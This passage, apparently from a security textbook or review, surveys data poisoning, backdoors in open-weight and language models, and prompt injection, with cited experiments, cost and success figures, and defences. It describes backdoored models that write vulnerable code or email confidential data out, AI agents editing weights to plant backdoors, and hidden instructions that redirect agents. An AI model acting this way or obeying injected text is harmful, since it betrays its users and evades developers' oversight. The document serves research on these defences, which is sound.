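*WAPP* (2026) tested a real system with this weakness, a firewall that learns from live traffic what each field of a web form normally contains and blocks everything else. Each test's training data included 990 harmless requests. On a username field, the learned rules were "degraded" when 0.2% of the traffic (about two requests) was poisoned and "broken" at 0.5% (about five). The ratings are based on how many malicious requests got through and how many of the rules admitted at least one.

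These numbers are far lower than in the averaging example, probably because a rule about permitted characters can widen after a single odd request, while an average moves gradually. The test also favored the attacker, because the poisoned requests entered the data as ones the firewall had not flagged. A filter that considered signals such as the number of different sources raised resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90% on a separate dataset. These results all come from test applications, so the percentages may not hold on a busy website.

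### Poisoned data that looks normal

The readings of 10 in the example are easy to spot, and a developer who notices them may throw away the whole dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning regression models, which predict a number instead of a category, has ignored this risk to the attacker. Earlier attacks were designed to do as much damage as possible, and the defences researchers built against them look for extreme values.

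Their attack also aims to keep the risk of detection low. This makes each poisoned point less harmful, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers consider this realistic for industrial data, which often comes from many sensors made by a few suppliers. Someone who finds a flaw in one sensor can take over many others with almost no extra effort.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attack still got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than one with no defence. One of those defences repeatedly trains the model on the data that fits best and discards the rest, so it could keep poisoned points that fit well and would discard genuine but unusual readings. For most of the defences, the user must also specify in advance what fraction of the data is poisoned, and a wrong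 guess can harm the model even when the data is clean. The researchers' own defence assesses each point using the model's uncertainty in that region, and improves on the others mainly when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned points.

### Why a backdoored model passes accuracy tests

In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors in neural networks in their paper *BadNets*. They were concerned that developers who pay someone else to train a model, or who download one, could receive a model with a backdoor. One of their networks recognized US road signs correctly but mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. The backdoor could also survive further training. After they retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

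An accuracy test measures the share of correct answers on a set of ordinary inputs. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the result. In the spam filter example, suppose the attacker makes up a word and adds it to enough training messages labelled "legitimate" to give it a weight of −4. The scam with "winner" and "free" scored 2.5. With the made-up word it scores −1.5, and the filter lets it through. If the other weights have not changed, every message without the word gets the same score as before. The clean data doesn't contain the word, so it can't correct the weight.

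Testing more inputs at random is unlikely to find a trigger, since a trigger of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of 10¹⁶ possible sequences. But a tester may not need the exact trigger, because a model may also respond to similar ones. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small language model to react to a reference to one internet standards document, and the model also reacted to references to other documents in the same series.

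Newer attacks often use a trigger that the victim supplies. In *Poison with Style*, a study of models that write code, the trigger is a programming style, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the victim's requests. When given code in that style, one set of poisoned models wrote code with a certain type of security flaw 95% of the time. Their scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5%. Someone who downloads a poisoned model could notice a drop that small only by comparing the model with a clean version, which they may not have.

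### Tampering with open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, change them and publish the result. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in such a model in about an hour, for less than $100. She described the experiment in a thread on X, which Antipov (2026) summarised for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* As a first test, she used extra training to change the model's coding style, and the model kept the new style even when she told it to go back to the old one.

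Ten training examples were then enough to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. It did so even on subjects the examples had not covered. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. A security review of the model's output would have a fair chance of catching a flaw that appeared whatever the request, but not one that appeared only with a rare trigger.

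Other experiments in 2026 did use a condition. David Kaplan of the security company Origin made a model that, when it processed confidential drug data, emailed a copy to an outside address and then answered the user normally. He used a LoRA adapter, a small file of adjustments to a model's weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter might store two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together hold 0.4% as many numbers. The software multiplies the two tables together and adds the result to the original. According to Red Hat (2026), Kaplan's adapter took up 35 MB and needed one graphics processor and 270 training examples.

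Many companies run open-weight models on their own computers so that their data stays in-house. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this doesn't protect them if the model runs an agent with tools such as email, because the model can send the data out itself.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE planted a similar backdoor in five open-weight models of different designs. The models behaved normally on every other task tested, but they added the malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets can affect coding agents in the same kind of way as poisoned copies of a model, including by making them run an attacker's commands.

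Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. In November 2026, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to put backdoors in models that read both images and text. The agents examined the weights, edited some of them directly and helped to design an image pattern too faint for people to see. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that each backdoor cost under $30, worked up to 100% of the time and changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which would be 6,000 weights in a model with two billion. Filtering training data can't stop this attack because the attack doesn't use any.

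### Getting someone to use the tampered model

These prices cover only the tampering, and the attacker still has to get the model into someone's system. Semgrep, a company that makes code-security tools, acknowledges in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It is still worried, because an expert can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does, but nobody can yet do this with a large model. If poisoning is that hard to detect, the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

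The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that people can at least examine open weights. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a detector that reads a model's internal values could tell almost perfectly when a backdoor was active. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, so the result doesn't show that the detector would find one planted by someone else. Microsoft (2026) has published research that it describes as groundwork for a scanner that could check large numbers of open-weight models.

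The post's better argument is that people who download a model can check whether the file has been replaced. Changing even one weight changes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Users who pin the official version, so that their software accepts only that exact file, will not receive a tampered copy by accident. Customers of a closed model have no such check, because the provider can replace the model without telling them.

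But few developers seem to use this protection. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel looked at 1,668 popular code repositories that use a common library for downloading models, and found that 99% were set up so that someone could swap the model unnoticed. A program that downloads a model by name alone gets whatever is stored under that name at the time, so an attacker who takes over the account can reach everyone who downloads from it.

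Pinning also doesn't help if the official version was poisoned from the start. Semgrep compares this to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. Compilers turn source code into software, and this one secretly added a backdoor to what it compiled, including later versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code. flyingpenguin answers that an independent group could retrain a model from verified data and compare the two. That would take a large budget and the original training data, which the developers of most open-weight models don't publish. Retraining would also reproduce any poison already in the data. Much of the training data for language models comes from public websites, where, as Anthropic points out, anyone can post.

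## Poisoning language models through the public web

An attacker can corrupt a language model by posting text on public websites only if four conditions hold: the attacker can place text where developers collect it, the text survives collection and filtering, enough of it reaches training, and its effect survives later training. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly in separate experiments with different kinds of poison.

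During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The developer then turns this base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning on examples of requests and good answers, and continues with training that rewards preferred answers or completed tasks. An outsider can get text into the pretraining data by publishing it online, but the post-training data is usually private. An attacker can also plant documents for a finished chatbot to find when it searches the web, but this doesn't change the model itself.

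### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most of the hundreds of papers on poisoning published by 2023 assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do it. They studied ten large image datasets, most of them with captions, whose publishers release only a list of web addresses with captions or names. Each user then downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone who buys such a domain can send a different picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset, while the caption stays the same.

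An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. Earlier attacks had worked with a share that small, but those attackers could also change the captions.

Poisoning a language model through Wikipedia requires timing. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But developers train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole site that Wikipedia publishes regularly, and the snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could predict to the minute when the program would reach an article and make a false edit just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the false version even after volunteers corrected the live page.

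Both weaknesses have simple remedies. The publisher of an image list can include a hash of each picture, so that the download program rejects any picture that has changed, even one that its owner has only resized. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, although the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Wikipedia could visit articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones. A hash only helps if someone recorded the page while it was clean, so it doesn't protect a developer who collects new text. These remedies also don't stop state-linked networks that publish propaganda in bulk, since they don't need expired domains.

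### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because they train on more text. To poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A simple backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

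The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of 50 after the trigger already indicated visibly garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training run and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

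Extra clean data would have diluted the poison in the detector that took an average, but it would not have weakened the backdoor in the spam filter, because the clean data never contained the trigger. A language model falls between these two cases, because its parameters serve many purposes. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German faded slowly. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

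*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a similar contrast from a simplified model that learns many separate quantities, each from the examples that concern it. Let r be the poisoned share of the data and τ the most that one example can shift a quantity. If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, the poison shifts each by about rτ, so the squared error is about (rτ)². If clean examples are scarce, most quantities receive no poison, but a share proportional to r shift by about τ, so the average squared error is about rτ². With τ = 1 and r = 0.001, the squared error is about one millionth in the first case and one thousandth in the second.

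A developer can lower τ by limiting the influence of extreme examples, but then the model learns less from genuine rare examples. With the best possible limit, the damage grows as r^(2 − 2/q) when clean data is ample and as r^(q/(q + 2)) when it is scarce, where q is larger if extreme examples are rarer in the clean data. For q = 2, these are r and √r, so removing 99% of the poison would cut the damage a hundredfold when clean data is ample but only tenfold when it is scarce.

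A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text is an extreme case of scarce clean data, so the theory is consistent with the finding that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor. This is only an analogy, because Halder and colleagues measure how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text and don't model backdoors.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and how the developer trains it. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. An outsider usually can't reach that dataset by posting online. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Under this formula, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five.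 They warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, moved the number from 20 to 90.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes models with 1 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in an agent with 4 billion parameters, the agent learned no backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Both studies found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

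*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is an exception. Its backdoor made a model answer in German when a prompt began with a certain user name. With 30,000 training examples, the backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of them were poisoned and never when all of them were. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could strengthen the backdoor. So developers can't count on clean data to dilute the poison, and researchers who test poisoned examples alone may badly underestimate their effect.

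### From a comment section to the training data

Even an attacker who needs only 250 documents has to get them into the training set, and publishing them online doesn't guarantee that. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an attacker's text would be included. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, so they looked at the rest of the web, where attackers can add text to other people's pages by leaving comments.

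To make their estimate, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the documents in Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with poisoned ones, written as short questions and answers, and ran the program that strips out menus and other clutter. The program kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

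Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about such things as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, which leaves about 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try 250/0.0013 pages, or roughly 190,000. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker could skip them and post only about 6,300 comments. In a larger count, however, about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to search about 820,000 random pages to find 6,300 suitable ones, which is still manageable for a program.

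The filters judge whole pages, so a false comment can get through if the article above it is decent. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the poisoned comments over several rounds to get past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often.

The calculation combines two studies that used poisoned texts of quite different lengths. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in the gibberish experiment. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments, or about 200,000.

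Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training, which removes gibberish more easily than other kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, whereas a claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%. With a backdoor meant to produce harmful answers, 70% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did, and without the trigger in the text, the model can't learn to link it to the harmful answer.

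The estimate may be too high for other reasons. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted only on test sites they ran, so they never faced the spam filters and moderators of real websites. They also tested only one set of filters, and the largest developers don't publish theirs.

Poisoning through advertisements did not work, although advertisers can pay to put their own words on thousands of pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the browser fetches any ads, and the researchers found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in the archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the ads appeared, but inside separate frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The text they did find came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray program code. The test covered only ads that networks place automatically, so it doesn't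 rule out sponsored articles.

### What later training removes

The gibberish experiments ended with pretraining, so they don't show whether that backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did test the backdoor that switched a model's language to German. When they trained the poisoned model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. This test favoured the developer, because the extra training directly targeted the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training similarly counters backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, because it teaches the model to refuse such requests, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid a behaviour the developer hasn't thought of.

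In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that made an agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which came from about 500,000 poisoned documents. They then used only clean data for three stages of post-training, which turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. An attacker could replace the program at that address at any time, so a single command memorised by the model would give them lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

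One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might well appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

| Parameters | File path: 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: 32 attempts |
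|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by noting that an agent in use meets the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success. The largest model was also dangerous when measured by single attempts. Without a trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

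Poisoned documents worked far better when they stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a maintenance note explaining what to run for certain files, than when they showed an assistant obeying the trigger in conversation. The prose documents produced the results in the table, while the conversations reached a success rate of only 3.2% for the largest model with the file path and 0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a habit of responding but not a false belief. Post-training even helped the attack. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path, success rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after instruction tuning, because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands.

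This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in every run. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, it did so on 0.8%, though each figure comes from a single run. If documents like these survived filtering as often as the comments did, about one in 25, an attacker would need to post about 63,000 to get 2,500 into the data, and more than 12 million to get 500,000 in.

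### Are larger models easier to poison?

Graf and colleagues found that, after instruction tuning, the danger shrinks with model size, whereas the table above suggests that it grows. They poisoned models with claims that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences that differed only in which company they praised. A score of 50% means no preference. The figures below are for a poison rate of 0.1% and include the percentage-point difference from a clean model of the same size.

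| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. The amount of poison can't explain the difference between the two studies. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text, so at a fixed percentage their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it kept less of the effect. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of poison. The percentage can't explain the difference either, since both studies found their trend at 0.1%.

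During pretraining, larger models seem to absorb at least as much poison as smaller ones. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift in brand preference before instruction tuning rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text and found that the larger ones lost more of their ability to predict clean text, relative to clean models of the same size. The studies' disagreement is about how much of the poison later training removes.

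A planted brand preference affects ordinary questions, for which pretraining also supplies plenty of honest text, whereas a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean data rarely or never contains. The brand preference is therefore closer to the theory's case of ample clean data, and the backdoor to its case of scarce data. This is a plausible explanation of why one effect fades and the other lasts, but the theory doesn't cover post-training, and a set of chat examples probably contains little about Citroën and Renault either.

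The studies also measure success differently. In the agent study, a model succeeds only if it reproduces a working command with the right address, and larger models are generally better at recalling exact strings. Part of the rise in success with model size may therefore reflect ability more than susceptibility. The brand test requires only a slight preference, which even a very small model can have. It is also coarse, with 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. After instruction tuning, the largest model's shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points whether the poison rate was 0.001% or 0.1%. The shift may be mostly noise, since it didn't respond to a hundredfold change in the poison rate.

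The agent study trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. The attack may have succeeded less often on the small models because they were small or because they saw much more clean text per parameter. Hu and colleagues also ran tests in which the training data grew with the model and the number of poisoned documents stayed at 50,000. With the rare string, the success rate after all post-training was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs, and results varied widely even between runs with identical settings, but they show no steady rise with size.

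The agent study is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but weaker evidence that larger models are more vulnerable in general. Planting both a brand preference and a backdoor in the same models, then putting them through the same post-training, would do more to settle the question than testing another model size.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that went through full agent training had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the most capable commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes.

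The most important unknown for an attacker is whether training a model to take harmful actions also requires a fixed number of documents, regardless of the size of the training set. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If the agent backdoor needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker has to get about 50 million documents past the filters. If one in 25 gets through, that means posting more than a billion. If 500,000 documents are enough at any scale, the attacker has to post only about 12 million, and those that get through would make up 0.001% of the data. The gibberish experiments support the second possibility, but those involved a much simpler behaviour.

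Developers now often add a training stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows whether it would weaken or preserve a backdoor. The agent experiments planted only one fixed command, so they do not show whether poisoned web pages could teach a model something more flexible, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program it writes.

None of these studies traced a text from a live website into a finished commercial model. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting, and Hu and colleagues inserted their documents directly into the training data, after the point where a filter might have removed them.

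## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a model reads

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in what a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user's. A trained model reads web pages, emails and files while it works, so one web page may be enough to make an agent run a harmful command. By comparison, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant such a command in an agent through its training data.

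### One sequence of tokens

If an email contains the words "mark this as legitimate", the spam filter adds up their weights like those of any other words and can't follow them as an instruction. A language model, however, receives its instructions as text. Software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates each new token from the whole sequence.

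Developers insert marker tokens to show where each part of the input begins, and they train the model to follow instructions from the developer and the user, not from a document. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and only training makes the model treat the text after them differently. Database software can avoid a similar problem by receiving commands and customers' data separately, so that nothing typed into a name field can run as a command. A language model has no such separation, and it can't ignore a document it has been asked to summarize.

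Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has hidden a sentence in white text on a white background that asks AI assistants to end their summaries with the word "marmalade". The assistant's software downloads the page and strips out the formatting, so the white sentence becomes text like the rest. It then adds this text to the same sequence as the user's request, and the model writes a summary one token at a time. At the end of the summary, the most likely next token would normally be the one that ends the answer, but the hidden sentence makes "marmalade" more likely. If the model's training has worked, the increase is too small to matter. Otherwise, the summary ends with "marmalade", and the user can't see the sentence that caused it.

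This is indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in content from a third party. In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a shop's chatbot write poems. A jailbreak instead aims to get harmful help that the model was trained to refuse.

Models seem to resist direct injection more easily than indirect injection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones in the company's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. One likely reason is that the developer always outranks the user, whereas a document may contain instructions that the user wants the model to follow, such as the installation steps in a manual.

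### Evasion, poisoning or a third kind?

Hiding text on a page that a model reads only once is a form of evasion, since the attacker alters an input and the parameters stay the same. Unlike in the image attacks, a perturbation budget has little meaning here, because the attacker can add a whole paragraph if the user never sees it. The attacker can also write the text in plain English without computing a gradient.

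A false document in a database is harder to classify as poisoning or evasion. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, picks the documents whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds their text to the model's input. Researchers call planting false documents in such a database "poisoning", and it does resemble poisoning in that one document can affect many users for months. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack of this kind that succeeded almost every time against systems with no defence. Under the definitions used here, however, the attack is evasion through a stored input, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Deleting the document ends the attack, whereas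 a backdoor in the parameters may survive retraining.

Apurba and colleagues tested both a false document and an injected instruction on a system that labels network traffic by comparing it with past records. They relabelled records of malicious traffic as benign for the first attack and added an instruction to a genuine record for the second. The instruction changed the system's answer 35% to 55% of the time when the system retrieved one record, but only 0.6% to 2.4% of the time when it retrieved several.

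The most useful defence against the relabelled records checked whether each record resembled others with the same label. Recovery, measured against the clean system's performance, was complete when 1% of the records were false and 57% when 30% were false. This check does little against an injected instruction, because the record containing it is genuine. The system used a small language model and was a poor detector even when not under attack, so these percentages may not apply to better detectors.

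In the third case, a company openly publishes a false claim about its product. This isn't prompt injection, because the claim contains no instruction. How to classify it depends on the company's aim, since the text could be identical in each situation. If the company wrote the claim for human readers, it is ordinary false advertising, even if a chatbot finds and repeats it. If the aim was to make chatbots that search the web give wrong answers, it is closer to evasion. If the aim was to get the claim into training data, like the comments favouring Citroën over Renault, it is poisoning.

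Prompt injection is better understood as a method than as a third kind of attack alongside evasion and poisoning, because those two terms describe what the attacker changes, while "injection" describes how the added text works. A planted database record can be false and also contain an instruction, so a defender has to check for both.

### When the model can act

If a chatbot only writes answers, an injection does harm only when someone believes or uses the answer, but an agent may act before its user sees anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email containing hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. The user triggers the attack just by asking for a summary of the inbox. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without having to choose a victim.

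That attack needs an agent that can read private messages and send email. Blocking email makes stealing the messages harder but may not prevent it. An agent that can make purchases also puts the user's money at risk. Permission to run programs may be the most dangerous, because a program can often do anything the user's account can do and may keep running after the agent has finished.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection results from how companies now deploy models. Defences designed for a system that only takes in and returns text are no longer enough once the system reads outside data and carries out actions. The review counts more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools to models through a common standard. Each tool comes with a description for the model to read, which gives attackers another place to put instructions.

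### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise systems, or move money. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks that worked well across different models. The version Anthropic used has 37 scenarios, in which agents write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen. The results below come from the developers' own system cards, not from the institutes.

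| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1%. The model was most vulnerable when operating a computer through the screen, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using tools.

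Small differences in the table mean little, because the developers tested under different conditions. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic turned off its prompt injection filters but left others on, and these sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. The figures also date from early September, and Anthropic has since released an upgrade (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

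The rate also depends on the choice of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reports a rate of 2.0% for the model on an earlier version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On the larger version, its rate more than doubled, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 20.0% to 27.0%.

Competitors wrote all these attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves out the models they attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. The benchmark therefore measures how well a new model resists existing attacks, and an attacker who can practise on the new model should succeed more often. Anthropic says that human testers consistently find more creative attacks than automated testers.

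### One attempt and many

A small chance of success per attempt can add up to a serious risk over repeated attempts, as in the tests that gave backdoored agents 32 attempts. OpenAI's figure of 99.79% means a failure rate of 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 50% chance in about 330.

Real attempts aren't independent, as Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5 show. An automated attacker, which Gray Swan had optimised on the same scenarios using earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If these successes had been spread at random, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13. About 1.7% of attempts worked in those 13 scenarios, and none worked in the rest. The overall rate therefore averages together tasks that are fairly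 safe and tasks that a persistent attacker will probably break.

Older models were much more vulnerable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, which equals 11 out of 14. Anthropic's July test of Opus 5 also used 14 such scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in one. If the tests are comparable, this is a large improvement in under six months.

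The Decoder reports that attacks on web browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. The true success rate of attacks in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a victim has set up an agent, and repeated attempts may get them detected. But attackers can spread their attempts over many victims. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email to a thousand inboxes would work once on average. The outcomes would probably be correlated because many of the agents run the same model, so one wording might fail everywhere and another might work on hundreds.

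### Training, filters, permissions and confirmation

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while checking that they can still complete legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own indirect injection test, which also uses GPT-Red, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Against Gray Swan's human-written attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that training helps most against attacks similar to those used in training.

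Some of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board with instructions to, for example, disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of the model. Anthropic uses one kind to look for injected instructions in web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them, and another to block dangerous actions. In the coding tests, the first kind reduced the number of scenarios broken from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 and from 23 to 15 for the older Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts barely changed, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both kinds of filter independently, but wording that makes an action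 look legitimate to one may do the same to the other, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

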